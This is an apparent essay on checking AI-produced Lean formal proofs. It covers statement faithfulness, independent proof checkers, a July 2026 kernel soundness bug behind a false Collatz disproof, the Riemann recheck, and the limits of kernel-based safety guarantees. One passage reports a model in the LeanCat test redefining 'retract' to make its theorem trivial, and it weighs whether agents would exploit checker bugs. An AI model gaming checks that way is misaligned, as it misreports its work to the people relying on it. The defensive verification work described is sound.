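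ATLAS is Meta's project to translate 26 whole textbooks into formal mathematics. Meta reported 45,000 formal declarations and mainly used other AI systems to check that they were faithful to the books. Members of the Lean community then read some of the output. Jack McCarthy examined a book in which Meta reported formalizing 56% of the target statements, and could not find one without a fatal error. Brian Nugent found that in the algebraic geometry part, the project had proved what Mathlib already contained and failed on everything else. These comments cover only parts of the library, but they are a good reason to read any ATLAS theorem about kernels closely before relying on it.

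Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can translate every text faithfully. Their example is a text about a polynomial equation p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0. The text defines N as the smallest natural number n for which the equation has no solution in natural numbers x₁, …, xₖ, and defines r as 1/(N + 1). It then contains the claim that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but if the equation has a solution for every n, N does not exist, and a faithful translator should refuse to translate the text.

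Deciding whether N exists is harder than the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program ever stops. For a fixed n, a search will find a solution if one exists, but otherwise it will run forever. Even a device that could settle each of these searches would leave infinitely many values of n to try. Bastounis and colleagues show that for nine or more unknowns, no algorithm can decide whether N exists for every polynomial, even with such a device. More complicated definitions lead to still harder problems, with no upper limit on the difficulty.

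Lean may accept a translation even when N does not exist. The equation x₁ + x₂ − n = 0 always has the solution x₁ = n, x₂ = 0, so N does not exist for this equation. But Lean's function sInf, which gives the smallest element of a set of natural numbers, returns 0 for the empty set. A translation that uses sInf therefore has N = 0 and r = 1, and the algebra still works.

The same thing could happen with the weather kernel. Suppose we start from a good day, and let N be the first day on which the chance of bad weather exceeds one third. There is no such day, but sInf gives N = 0. Lean would then accept a proof that N is at most 10, which a reader would take to mean that the pump operator's limit is exceeded within ten days.

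The impossibility result applies to a translator that must always give an answer and never make a mistake. A translator can avoid deciding whether N exists by requiring the prover to prove it. For example, Lean's function Nat.find returns the smallest number with a property, but only if the user supplies a proof that some number has it. If N does not exist, no such proof is possible, and the failure exposes the problem. If N does exist, the prover may still never manage to prove it, so this does not contradict the theorem. But the theorem does not prevent good translations of most texts. Like the undecidability results for kernels, it rules out a universal procedure and implies little about a particular case. Default values such as sInf's are the more practical danger.

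### The dispute over Navier–Stokes

Bastounis and colleagues apply their argument to OpenAI's proof that a smooth force can make a fluid's speed grow without limit. They compare the company's paper with its Lean code and find that the two prove some intermediate results differently.

One difference is that the Lean version of a lemma is weaker than the paper's, because it assumes bounds on m + 5 derivatives of a function F rather than m + 4. The lemma bounds the first m derivatives of the function obtained by dividing each Fourier coefficient of F by a number that may be small. At frequency k, taking m derivatives multiplies the coefficient by up to about |k|ᵐ, and the division multiplies it by at most about |k|. Bounds on m + 4 derivatives make F's coefficients shrink at least as fast as 1/|k|ᵐ⁺⁴, so the resulting terms shrink at least as fast as 1/|k|³, which has a finite sum over all non-zero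 frequencies in two dimensions. The Lean proof uses 1/|k|⁴ instead, so it needs the extra derivative.

The other main example is a bound on a term involving pressure, which the paper uses to show that two solutions have the same velocity. The bound in Lean contains an extra quantity, the size of the gradient of the velocity difference. The proofs also differ, since the paper cites a theorem about certain integral operators and the Lean proof uses a more elementary property of the same operators.

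These comparisons support the conclusion that the Lean code does not verify the paper line by line, but they do not cast doubt on the final theorem. A formal proof establishes its own statement by its own steps, and the Lean proof needed only the weaker lemma. Bastounis and colleagues accept this. They write that the code "merely tells us that the theorem is correct", and they make no claim about whether the written proof is right.

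The mismatch does matter to anyone who uses the intermediate results. The error bound B/√n for the Gaussian kernel is 0.05 when B = 5 and n = 10,000. Suppose a paper proves this bound on the way to a theorem that the error tends to zero, while the Lean version proves only 2B/√n. The final theorem is equally secure, but an engineer who needs an error of at most 0.05 has a formal guarantee of only 0.10. The engineer should cite the formal lemma or have someone formalize the printed one.

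No one seems to have published a detailed reply to Bastounis and colleagues. However, Timothy Chow had anticipated part of the issue in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, a discussion started by Rute (2025). Chow pointed out that it is much harder to confirm that Lean has validated a lemma in a preprint than to confirm a proof of a well-known conjecture. The average referee would struggle to match the lemma with its formal version, even with the author's help. Buzzard's first question is also about the theorem's statement, and one can answer it without comparing the proofs.

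For Navier–Stokes, the important comparison is therefore between the final Lean theorem and the prize problem. According to OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler*, the code proves that for every positive viscosity there are smooth starting conditions and a smooth force for which no smooth solution with bounded energy lasts for all time. Charles Fefferman's official problem statement from 2000 lists this as one of the possible answers. Bastounis and colleagues do not identify an error in the final Lean statement.

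The formal statement matched the official problem, but the official problem was broader than the question most experts cared about. Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that most experts took the problem to be about fluids with no outside force. In September, three mathematicians proved that OpenAI's method cannot work without such a force.

### Ways to check a statement

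Someone who knows the subject has to read the statement and the definitions behind it, so it helps to keep both short. lean-eval keeps extra definitions to about a page and has people review each new problem. It also helps to settle the statement before anyone has a proof. In the discussion Rute started, Elliot Glazer judged in December 2025 that people had already thoroughly scrutinized Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis.

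Rute recommends putting the target theorem in a separate "challenge file", with a placeholder for the proof. Software such as SafeVerify can then compare a finished proof with this file, but Rute warns that the file itself may be wrong. Careful readers also miss errors, as they did with the 28 faulty statements in PutnamBench.

Sanity lemmas, small theorems that should be true if a definition has its intended meaning, can catch errors that readers miss. For positive definite kernels, one could prove that the Gaussian kernel qualifies and that the kernel with the cut-off at distance 1 does not. The definition that allows only non-negative weights correctly accepts the Gaussian kernel, which is never negative, but it also accepts the cut-off kernel. Examples that a definition should reject are therefore as important as examples it should accept.

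A few examples can't establish that a definition is right. A definition that considers only sets of up to three points correctly accepts the Gaussian kernel and rejects the one with the cut-off. But it also accepts the earlier kernel with values 1 and −0.001, which fails only on sets of at least 1,002 points. A theorem of the form "exactly when", such as Bochner's, is a stronger test. Bochner's theorem would be false if the definition of "positive definite" were wrong for any of the functions the theorem covers. If the definition were too loose, some of these functions would qualify without being the characteristic function of any probability distribution, and if it were too strict, some characteristic functions would not qualify.

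A statement can also go wrong because nothing satisfies its assumptions. Da Costa and colleagues showed that the Gaussian kernel on a circle, with distance measured along the arc, is not positive definite for any width. A theorem about prediction on the circle might still assume that it is, since the assumption looks reasonable. One can prove anything from a false assumption, including that the prediction error is zero, and Lean would be right to accept the proof. To guard against this, the writer can construct an example in Lean and prove that it meets all the assumptions at once.

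The example should resemble the intended use. If the theorem is about the Gaussian kernel on any space with a distance, a one-point space and a straight line both satisfy the assumption, but neither shows that the theorem applies to a circle. Even a good example shows only that the assumptions are consistent, not that they hold for a particular pump.

Another approach is to have two people or AI systems write the formal statement independently, and then to prove in Lean that the two versions are equivalent. Any two true statements are logically equivalent, even if one is about prime numbers and the other about fluids, so a prover that has proved both versions can derive the equivalence from those proofs. A short proof that only unfolds the definitions is much better evidence that the two versions mean the same thing.

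Comparing the definitions on every possible input is better still. For example, one writer might define a positive definite kernel by the usual test with points and weights. Another might require that k(x, y) be the inner product of φ(x) and φ(y) for some map φ into a Hilbert space. A proof that every kernel k satisfies both definitions or neither would show that they mean the same thing. If the first writer had allowed only non-negative weights, the kernel with the cut-off would satisfy the first definition but not the second, so the two would not be equivalent.

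The comparison misses any mistake that both writers make. Two copies of the same AI model, given the same English sentence, might both forget that Lean's natural numbers include 0. Their versions of Fermat's Last Theorem would then be equivalent but false.

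## Checking the proof with independent proof checkers

A correct formal statement still needs a valid proof. A proof of 13 million lines is too long for people to check by reading, but Lean's small proof checker rechecks every step, wherever the proof came from. People therefore have to trust only that program and the procedure for running it on the right theorem.

### How one program can check any proof

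In Lean, a proof is an expression, and the statement it proves is the expression's type, much as 7 is an expression whose type is the natural numbers. A proof checker computes the expression's type and compares it with the formal statement. Every tactic has to produce such an expression, according to Lean's reference manual.

For example, the proof of the earlier theorem about the kernel of reduction modulo n is ZMod.ker_intCastAddHom n, which applies the library theorem ZMod.ker_intCastAddHom to n. The checker has already checked the library theorem, which holds for every natural number. It confirms that n is a natural number, substitutes n into the library theorem and compares the result with the earlier theorem's statement. The two are the same, so it accepts the proof.

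How much more checking a proof needs depends on where it came from. The Lean Language Reference distinguishes honest attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which try to trick the user. It counts AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed as malicious. For an honest attempt, the editor's marks of success and the list of axioms are enough to check. A malicious one is harder to check because a Lean file can contain programs that run while Lean builds it. Such a program might change the notation so that a familiar-looking statement means something else, add a theorem without sending it through the checker, or delete files on the computer.

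### A full recheck in order

The recheck starts with the challenge file, which someone writes before looking at the proof. For the product of two kernels, it could contain the line "import Mathlib" and the earlier theorem product_of_kernels, with "sorry" as its proof. Because the file imports only Mathlib, nothing in the prover's own library can affect what the theorem means. The prover's solution file must contain a theorem with the same name and statement, but with an actual proof in place of "sorry".

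Next, someone compiles the solution in a sandbox, an isolated environment from which a program cannot reach the rest of the computer. This answers the second of Buzzard's four questions, whether the code compiles. The compilation should start from the source code, since a compiled file supplied with the proof might not match it.

The third step is to list the axioms that the theorem uses. The list shows any placeholders, added axioms, and "native" computation, in which Lean runs a compiled program and records its answer as an axiom. Suppose an agent uses exact elimination to prove that a large matrix of fractions is positive semidefinite. The proof checker can do the arithmetic itself, but native computation is faster. If the agent uses native computation, the theorem also depends on Lean's compiler, which independent checkers do not have, so they cannot confirm the program's answer.

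The list of axioms a proof uses can change even when the proof does not. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes a recheck of 26 Lean files that support claims on an AI-written website. Under Lean 4.36.0, two files no longer compiled, and eight theorems in the others listed an extra standard axiom because Lean had found a different proof of a basic fact about numbers. The meaning of the theorems had not changed, but anyone who repeats a check needs to know which version of Lean to use.

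In the fourth step, Lean exports the theorem, its proof and everything they depend on to a data file. The file contains no programs to run, so any malicious code in the source stays in the sandbox.

Finally, a program called comparator compares the exported theorem with the challenge and passes the proof to one or more checkers. It compares the underlying expressions and all the definitions they use, so a change of notation makes no difference. This answers Buzzard's third question, whether the code proves the theorem as stated. The fourth is whether the proof exploits a bug in Lean's official checker. Users guard against this by adding the option "--paranoid", which also runs several independent checkers. The proof then passes only if all of them accept it.

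Even then, according to the Lean Language Reference, users must trust the soundness of Lean's logic, the sandbox, comparator itself and the challenge file. They must also trust that the checkers do not all share an error that the proof exploits.

### The false disproof of July 2026

The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and otherwise multiply it by 3 and add 1. Starting from 6, for example, gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, produced with AI assistance, that the conjecture is false. The proof contained no placeholders. Lean's official checker accepted it, and so did nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

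The proof was invalid. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, writes that both checkers accepted it because of two unrelated errors. The official checker lacked a check in its handling of nested inductive types, which are data types that contain themselves inside another type, such as a tree in which each node holds a list of smaller trees. Nanoda made that check, but Kumar used a week-old version that lacked a different one.

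| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| About July 21 | Nanoda's developer fixes its error after a report by Jeremy Chen. |
| July 25 | Kumar publishes the "disproof". |
| July 28 | Kiran Gopinathan reduces it to a short proof of "False" and reports the error in Lean. The developers propose a fix an hour later and release it the same day. |
| August 1 | De Moura publishes the postmortem. |

Gopinathan's reduction showed that the problem was not specific to the Collatz conjecture. Any statement follows from "False", so the same trick could have "proved" that 1 − xy + x²y² is a positive definite kernel.

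Exporting the proof did not protect against the error. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)*, the error could also cause comparator, which did not run nanoda by default at the time, to accept the proof. An up-to-date nanoda would have rejected it. The independent checker lean4lean would not have caught the error, because its code for inductive types was ported from the official code and had the same error.

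The developers made the official checker stricter about nested types and added the exploit to a public set of tests. They also made nanoda a default part of comparator's online version and began tracking its updates daily. Meanwhile Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used an AI system specialised in cybersecurity to help them look for more errors in the official checker. The search found several, which the developers fixed.

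Earlier that month, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* had announced a fix for another soundness bug, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. A malicious program could exploit that bug only by running in the same process as the checker, so it did not affect comparator.

AI systems can evidently find such errors, but it is less clear that they would exploit one unprompted to avoid writing a difficult proof. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports never having seen an AI agent try this unless someone explicitly asked it to. Breitner works on Lean's checkers and would probably have heard of a clear case. Still, agents take other shortcuts. For example, a model in the LeanCat test redefined "retract" to make its theorem trivial. Training that rewards every accepted proof would also reinforce an exploit that a model came across by accident. Running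 another checker on a proof usually takes little work compared with producing it, so it makes sense to do so even before anyone has seen an agent exploit an error unprompted.

### Paulson's objection

Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, drew a different lesson from the Collatz episode. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had detected an error that a proof assistant's own checker had missed. Nanoda had just failed to detect one. He compared storing complete proofs for a second checker to towing a spare car everywhere, only to find that it doesn't start when the first one breaks down.

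Isabelle descends from a design by Robin Milner that does not need stored proofs. Theorems are a protected type of data that any program can create, but only by calling a few trusted functions. One such function might take the theorems "A" and "A implies B" and return the theorem "B". The system can then discard the steps that produced a theorem, which saves memory.

Two days after Paulson's post, de Moura reported that nanoda had caught all the further errors found in the follow-up search. According to a release note in the Lean Language Reference, some of the soundness bugs fixed in that release survived export, so comparator would have missed them unless it also ran a checker like nanoda. This partly answers Paulson's claim, because it shows that an independent checker can catch errors that the official one misses. But these errors came from a deliberate search, so Paulson may still be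 right that no independent checker had ever exposed a false proof that someone had presented as genuine.

The Collatz proof relied on a separate error in each program, and one of those errors had already been fixed. This also weakens it as evidence against independent checkers. Users can guard against such failures by keeping their checkers up to date and choosing ones that do not share code.

Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions* argues that stored proofs use less memory than people often assume, since Lean usually doesn't load them when one file imports another. Storing them also lets a different machine check a proof later. The bug of July 22 shows why this is useful even without a second checker, since running the official checker in a separate process was enough to prevent the attack.

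Paulson's other argument is harder to answer. Lean builds general rules for inductive types into its trusted checker, and the Collatz error was in that part of the checker. Isabelle constructs these types from simpler principles outside its trusted core, so a mistake in the construction makes it fail instead of producing a contradiction. Paulson calls this "honest toil". For people who care most about soundness, he recommends HOL Light or HOL4, which have especially small cores. He acknowledges that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, though he thinks it has had far fewer than some other systems.

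Lean's developers have since taken some steps in this direction. They are simplifying the logic to make checkers easier to write. In August, Breitner released a tool that constructs any of Lean's inductive types from five basic ones, with proofs that the result behaves correctly.

### A proof about the checker

*Lean4Lean* (2024) describes three ways to make a checker more trustworthy: test it, write another one independently, or prove that it is correct. Soundness bugs tend to occur in cases the developer never thought of, which a proof covers but tests often miss.

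In a first attempt, begun on July 30, Breitner asked Claude to modify nanoda so that it would use set theory to justify each step of every check. If it replaced one expression with another, for example, it would also prove that both stood for the same set. The attempt did not try to prove anything about the checker as a whole. The modified checker worked for a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the extra work made it too slow for practical use.

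The next attempt led to con-leche, a checker that Claude wrote in Lean and proved consistent under "heavy supervision" by Breitner (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). "Consistent" means that any collection of definitions and theorems that con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. The model turns each type into a set and each expression of that type into an element of the set. A true statement becomes a set with one element, a false statement becomes the empty set, and a proof of a statement is an element of that statement's set. If con-leche accepted a proof of 2 + 2 = 5, the proof would be an element of the empty set, which is impossible.

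The argument assumes that the set theory used for the model is consistent. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable because, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent system as strong as Lean can prove its own consistency.

The official checker checked con-leche's consistency proof, so an error in the official checker could have let a flawed proof through. But the official checker only has to be right about this one proof. If the proof is valid, it covers every file that anyone will ever give con-leche, including files designed to exploit the official checker. Triggering errors like those of July also required a program that sent the official checker a malformed definition, which someone writing an honest consistency proof has no reason to do. Other checkers can recheck the proof too. Lean's *Checker "kiota"*, a page of test results for a checker written from scratch in Rust,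 shows that kiota accepted the con-leche development in under three minutes.

The circularity would matter if Lean's logic were inconsistent, because then one could prove anything in Lean, including the consistency of con-leche. The formal proof therefore cannot rule out such an inconsistency by itself. However, it follows a model of Lean's logic by Mario Carneiro, one of Mathlib's founders, and experts can examine the idea behind that model without relying on Lean.

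A correct algorithm can still give wrong results if the software that runs it has errors. Con-leche depends on Lean's compiler and on its runtime, the low-level code that handles things like memory and large numbers. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes one such error, in a function that extracts pieces of strings. It made Lean's editor mark a nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as successful. The error was outside the proof checker and affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1.

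To protect against errors in Lean's compiler and runtime, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, then used a tool called Aeneas to prove in Lean that the translation, con-ron, follows con-leche's algorithm. A fault in Lean's compiler or runtime is unlikely to exist in Rust's, so a false proof would have little chance of passing both programs.

Carneiro's lean4lean project aims at the same kind of guarantee in a different way. Its checker closely follows the official one, which made it vulnerable to the Collatz error but also means that we would learn a lot about the official design by proving this checker correct. In July the proof did not yet cover inductive types, and de Moura believes completing this part would have exposed the error. In October he expected the verification to take a few more months. By December Breitner had heard that AI had finished the underlying theory,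 though nobody had published it.

### Rechecking the Riemann proof

The Lean and Mathlib communities publicly applied the whole procedure to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. They certified the proof on November 21, 2026, a day after its release, and announced that it met all four of Buzzard's criteria. They had written a challenge file that imported only Mathlib. Two programs, comparator and a separate comparison tool in con-leche, confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it.

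Dozens of people compiled the library and obtained the same export file, which is about 61.6 gigabytes. *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German news report, mentions that one of these builds ran in a sandbox without network access and reproduced the file byte for byte.

Sutherland published the results of each check on the first day. All 175,187 modules of the library compiled without errors, and the official checker accepted them all. The main theorems used only the three standard axioms. The independent checkers gave the following results.

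| Checker | Language | Origin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| nanoda | Rust | Written independently by Bailey | Accepted in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads |
| con-leche | Lean | Written and proved consistent by Claude | Accepted in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 threads |
| con-ron | Rust | Translated from con-leche | Declined at first, accepted by November 21 |
| lean4lean | Lean | Modelled on the official checker | Accepted all modules, five of them only after a rerun with a higher limit on steps |

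"Declined" means that a checker stopped without accepting or rejecting the proof. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean 4.36.0 declined because they did not support one of the data types in the proof, so Sutherland used a newer version of con-leche. A script that treated every result except a rejection as a success would have counted the first two runs as passes.

Claude helped write the proof and wrote con-leche, and Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, so nanoda's separate origin is useful. The checks do not depend on Sutherland's computer, because anyone with about 100 gigabytes of memory and 70 gigabytes of disk space can download the export and run them again. The Riemann library uses Lean 4.33.1, which contains the string error found by Trail of Bits. Neither checker was built with that version, since nanoda is written in Rust and Sutherland built con-leche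 with Lean 4.36.0.

Sutherland also tested the theorem by deriving consequences from it. One of them follows from a criterion by Jeffrey Lagarias. For a positive whole number n, let H be 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. The Riemann hypothesis is true exactly when, for every n, the sum of the divisors of n is at most

H + exp(H)·ln(H).

For n = 6, the divisors add up to 12 and the bound is about 12.8. Sutherland combined Alpöge's proof with someone else's formalization of this criterion to prove the inequality, and the resulting proof passed all the checks. The statement of the inequality doesn't involve the zeta function, so readers can understand it without examining Mathlib's definition.

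### Proofs too large for an ordinary computer

A proof's size can make even the first steps of rechecking it difficult. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Buzzard tried to compile its 13 million lines in a sandbox, but the computer quickly ran out of memory. According to Xena, Buzzard told Anthropic that nothing could be claimed about the proof until the code compiled. The company then provided temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the code compiled on it.

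Rechecking an export takes less work than compiling the source, because tactics don't have to search for proofs again. Con-leche needed about 50 gigabytes of memory for the Riemann proof, although the Riemann library is larger than the Fermat one. The export contains the statement and the complete proof, so someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can check the export without compiling the source.

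The Riemann export takes up about 3,600 bytes for each line of source code, so at that rate the export of a billion-line library would need 3.6 terabytes. De Moura reports that people in the Lean community are already proposing libraries of that size, and that one existing project has more than 50 million lines. He says the current approach to independent checking will not scale to such projects. Lean's developers are working on a more compact file format and on incremental checking, which would recheck only what has changed. Some checkers already have trouble with much smaller projects. For example, Kiota accepts Mathlib but declined OpenAI's proof about fluid flow.

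Most theorems about kernels are far below these limits. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads, and a theorem such as Schur's adds almost no time. Since version 4.35.0, Lean has included the command "lake check --paranoid", which exports a whole project and runs the official checker and all four independent ones on it. The command does not compare the theorem with a challenge file, so users who did not write the statement themselves still need comparator.

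## From a proved theorem to a claim that a system is safe

A theorem with a valid proof can still support a false safety claim if one of its assumptions is not true of the real system.

### An error bound with an unknown norm

Suppose the operator of a pump wants to run it at a new speed. Let f(x) be the safety margin at speed x, which is positive as long as the motor stays below its temperature limit. The operator knows f exactly at a few speeds x₁, …, xₙ and has to predict it at another speed x. Kernel interpolation predicts g(x), where g is the function with the smallest RKHS norm that matches all the measurements. The error satisfies

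|f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ‖f‖ · s(x),

where s(x) depends on the kernel and the speeds but not on f, so a program can compute it. Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026), in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, explain why such bounds matter for safety: a finite number of measurements limits the error at every x. The proof has three steps.

1. The function f − g is zero at every measured speed. By the reproducing property, it is orthogonal to each kₓᵢ, and therefore to every weighted sum of them.
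2. Let q be the weighted sum of the functions kₓᵢ that is closest to kₓ, and let s(x) be the distance ‖kₓ − q‖. Then f(x) − g(x) = ⟨f − g, kₓ⟩ = ⟨f − g, kₓ − q⟩, which is at most ‖f − g‖ · s(x) in absolute value.
3. Since g is itself a weighted sum of the functions kₓᵢ, it is orthogonal to f − g. So ‖f‖² = ‖g‖² + ‖f − g‖², and ‖f − g‖ is at most ‖f‖.

For the Gaussian kernel with σ = 1 and a single measurement, f(0) = 0.3, we have s(x) = √(1 − exp(−x²)). At speed 0.1, s is about 0.1 and the predicted margin is about 0.3. If the norm of f is at most 1, the error is at most 0.1, so the true margin is at least 0.2 and the new speed is safe. If the norm is 5, the error can be as large as 0.5, and some function with that norm equals 0.3 at speed 0 and about −0.2 at speed 0.1. If f were that function, an operator who assumed a norm of 1 could validly prove from that assumption that speed 0.1 is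 safe, but the motor would overheat at that speed.

The norm of g never exceeds the norm of f, so the data give only a lower limit on the norm of f. More measurements can therefore show that the assumed norm is too low, but not that it is high enough. In the example the limit is 0.3, so the true norm could be 1, 5 or 500.

The function also has to belong to the RKHS. The RKHS of the Gaussian kernel contains no constant function except zero, so the assumption would fail for every finite norm bound even in the seemingly easy case where the margin is 0.3 at every speed.

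### SafeOpt

Bayesian optimisation looks for the best setting of a system in few experiments, using a statistical model of the results so far to choose the next one. In safe Bayesian optimisation, every experiment along the way also has to be safe. The best-known method is SafeOpt, which Yanan Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, describe how it works. The user supplies at least one setting that is known to be safe, a threshold h that f must not fall below, and a limit L on how fast f can change. SafeOpt then repeats these steps:

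1. From the noisy measurements so far, compute a prediction μ(x) and an uncertainty σ(x) for every setting x. The range from μ(x) − βσ(x) to μ(x) + βσ(x) is supposed to contain f(x).
2. Add every setting that is close enough to a safe one. If the range at a safe setting starts at 0.5, h is 0 and L is 2, then all settings within a distance of 0.25 are safe.
3. Among the safe settings, keep those that might be the best and those that might make the safe set larger. Test the one with the widest range.

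The factor β is the limit on the norm of f plus a term for the noise. If that limit is correct, then with a probability the user chooses, such as 99%, all the ranges contain f throughout the run and SafeOpt never tests an unsafe setting. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016), which adapted the method to robots, proves safety under the same assumption of a bounded norm.

As far as Fiedler and colleagues knew, every implementation replaced the correct β with a rule of thumb, often a constant such as 2 or 3. To see whether this mattered, they ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on an artificial function whose norm they knew. In the runs that used the proper formula for β, they set the permitted failure rate to 1%, which allowed up to about 100 of those runs to fail.

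| How β was chosen | Runs with an unsafe experiment |
|---|---|
| Rule of thumb | 2,862 |
| Formula, with the norm set too low (2.5) | 1,338 |
| Formula, with the true norm | 0 |

The theorem held without exception when its assumption was true, but Fiedler and colleagues know of no way to get the norm of a realistic unknown function from what an engineer knows about it. Mathematicians have many formulas for the norm, but none starts from facts such as how quickly a motor heats up. Engineers can't find the norm by trial and error either, because the safety requirement applies from the first experiment. A very high guess at the norm makes the ranges so wide that SafeOpt may get stuck at its starting point, and no one knows what counts as a high guess.

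Their alternative, LoSBO, takes the norm out of the safety argument. After measuring y at a setting x, it treats another setting x′ as safe if

y − E − L · (distance from x to x′) ≥ h,

where E is the largest possible measurement error. The proof takes one line: f(x) is at least y − E, and f can't fall faster than L allows. LoSBO still uses a kernel to decide which safe setting to test next, so a badly chosen kernel can slow the search but can't make it unsafe.

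Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, reply that E and L are unknown too, and that L is about as hard to estimate as the norm. The objection is fair but misses part of LoSBO's appeal. A motor engineer can argue about whether the temperature could rise by more than 2 degrees per unit of speed, but hardly anyone could argue about whether an RKHS norm is 1 or 5.

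### Estimating the norm

Tokmak and colleagues estimate the norm from the data instead of guessing it. They generate 1,000 random functions that fit the measurements up to noise, compute their norms, and use one of the highest as the estimate. On an artificial function with norm 5, SafeOpt ran unsafe experiments when it assumed a norm of 1, and it was too cautious to find the best setting when it assumed 25. Their method ran no unsafe experiments and found the best setting. It also tuned the controller of a real pendulum in 30 iterations without an unsafe experiment.

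The safety theorem for this method assumes that the norm of the true function behaves like another random draw from the same source as the 1,000 norms. Tokmak and colleagues concede that this is a prior belief about which functions occur in nature. In their test, the estimate was too low for only 2 of 200 functions, but they had built those functions from random weighted sums too, so the assumption was probably roughly true. With the settings they used, the theorem guarantees a safe run with a probability of about 89%, which is low for a system that must never fail.

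Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler later worked together on the problem, measuring f on finer and finer grids and tracking how the norm of the interpolant rises towards the norm of f. For many common kernels, they prove how fast the gap closes as the grid gets finer, which lets them fit a curve and extrapolate. One of their two algorithms aims for an upper limit on the norm. They write that it always gave one in their tests, but for the function sin(2πx) and one of the kernels, their results list an estimate of 4.49873, which is below the true norm of 4.49880. Such a small difference would rarely matter in practice, but it shows that the estimate is not a proved bound. The researchers acknowledge that applying their theory to finitely many points is partly heuristic.

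The method also requires exact measurements that are safe to take anywhere. It works only in a few dimensions and doesn't yet cover the Gaussian kernel. It suits cases where f is itself a computer program. For example, Wenzel and colleagues approximate a slow controller for a chemical reactor with a faster one, and nothing can overheat while they sample the slow one. They estimated a norm of about 46, and the resulting error bound held at every point of a fine grid. SafeOpt, by contrast, is used where measurements are noisy and measuring at an unsafe point can destroy the machine.

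*Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) allows more kinds of noise but still takes the norm as known, and *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still assumes a known bound on it. The second paper correctly points out that no one can certify a system as safe without assuming something about the unknown system. We therefore have to choose which assumption to make, and some are easier to check than others.

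*A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026), a review, reports that most applications still set β to a constant. It describes the resulting behaviour as "cautious" and says it may well be useful, although the constant often voids the guarantee. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) states that safety depends on a norm bound and that no one can currently ensure that methods like SafeOpt are safe in practice.

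### From one step to two hundred

Now suppose an AI agent runs the pump and takes one action per step. A Markov kernel describes how the system moves from state to state, and one of the states is "failed". Assume that in every working state the probability of failing at the next step is at most 0.001. Then the probability of failing within 200 steps is at most 0.2. To prove this, note that the probability that the first failure happens at any particular step is at most 0.001, and add up the 200 steps. The steps don't have to be independent. (Multiplying the chances of survival gives a slightly better limit, 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 0.18.)

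The theorem is easy to prove in Lean, but its assumption must hold in every working state. An evaluation usually measures an average. For example, testers might take 1,000 states from old logs, let the agent act once in each, and count the failures.

Suppose the pump has just reported an error in 10 of these 1,000 states. The agent fails with probability 0.1 in those states and never fails in the others. The testers should expect about one failure in 1,000 tests, an average failure rate of 0.001. This average matches the number in the theorem, but it does not establish that 200 steps are at least 80% safe.

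But suppose this agent responds to an error by restarting the pump, and the restart causes another error. The agent then spends every second step in an error state. In 200 steps it faces the 10% risk 100 times, so its probability of surviving is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003. The theorem is true and the test result is accurate, but error states are much more common in operation than in the logs.

The proof suggests a repair, because it adds up the probabilities of failure at each step, and each of these is an average over the states that the agent is in at that step. So the bound of 0.2 needs only an average failure probability of 0.001 over the states that the running system visits at each step. Testers can't get this average from old logs, but they can test complete runs instead, without using the theorem. If 14 independent runs of 200 steps all end without a failure, they can reject a failure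 probability above 0.2 with 95% confidence, because 0.8¹⁴ is less than 0.05.

This takes far fewer trials than testing the original assumption. Testers would need almost 3,000 trials without a failure to show, with the same confidence, that the probability of failure in a single state is at most 0.001, and they would have to repeat this for every state. However, complete runs are evidence only about the conditions under which they took place. If someone can steer the agent into an error state on purpose, 14 runs without a failure are weak evidence of what will happen. A limit that holds in every state would still apply, which is a good reason to try to prove one from the agent's design rather than estimate it.

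### A verified program and the computer under it

Software is the most favourable case for formal proof, because a program is already a formal object. But a proof may not cover all of the program that people run. Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a Lean version of the compression library zlib, and proved theorems about it. One of the main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original data.

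The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how its author asked Claude to look for security flaws in the code of lean-zip. The author had removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude would not give up on code it believed to be correct. Sixteen testing programs ran lean-zip on altered and malformed files more than 105 million times over about 19 hours. They found no memory errors in the verified code, an impressive result for this type of software, but they did find two flaws outside it.

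The first was in the part that reads archive files. Each archive records how much data it contains, and lean-zip reserved that much memory without checking. A 156-byte file with a recorded size of several exabytes could crash the program. The agents had proved nothing about this part.

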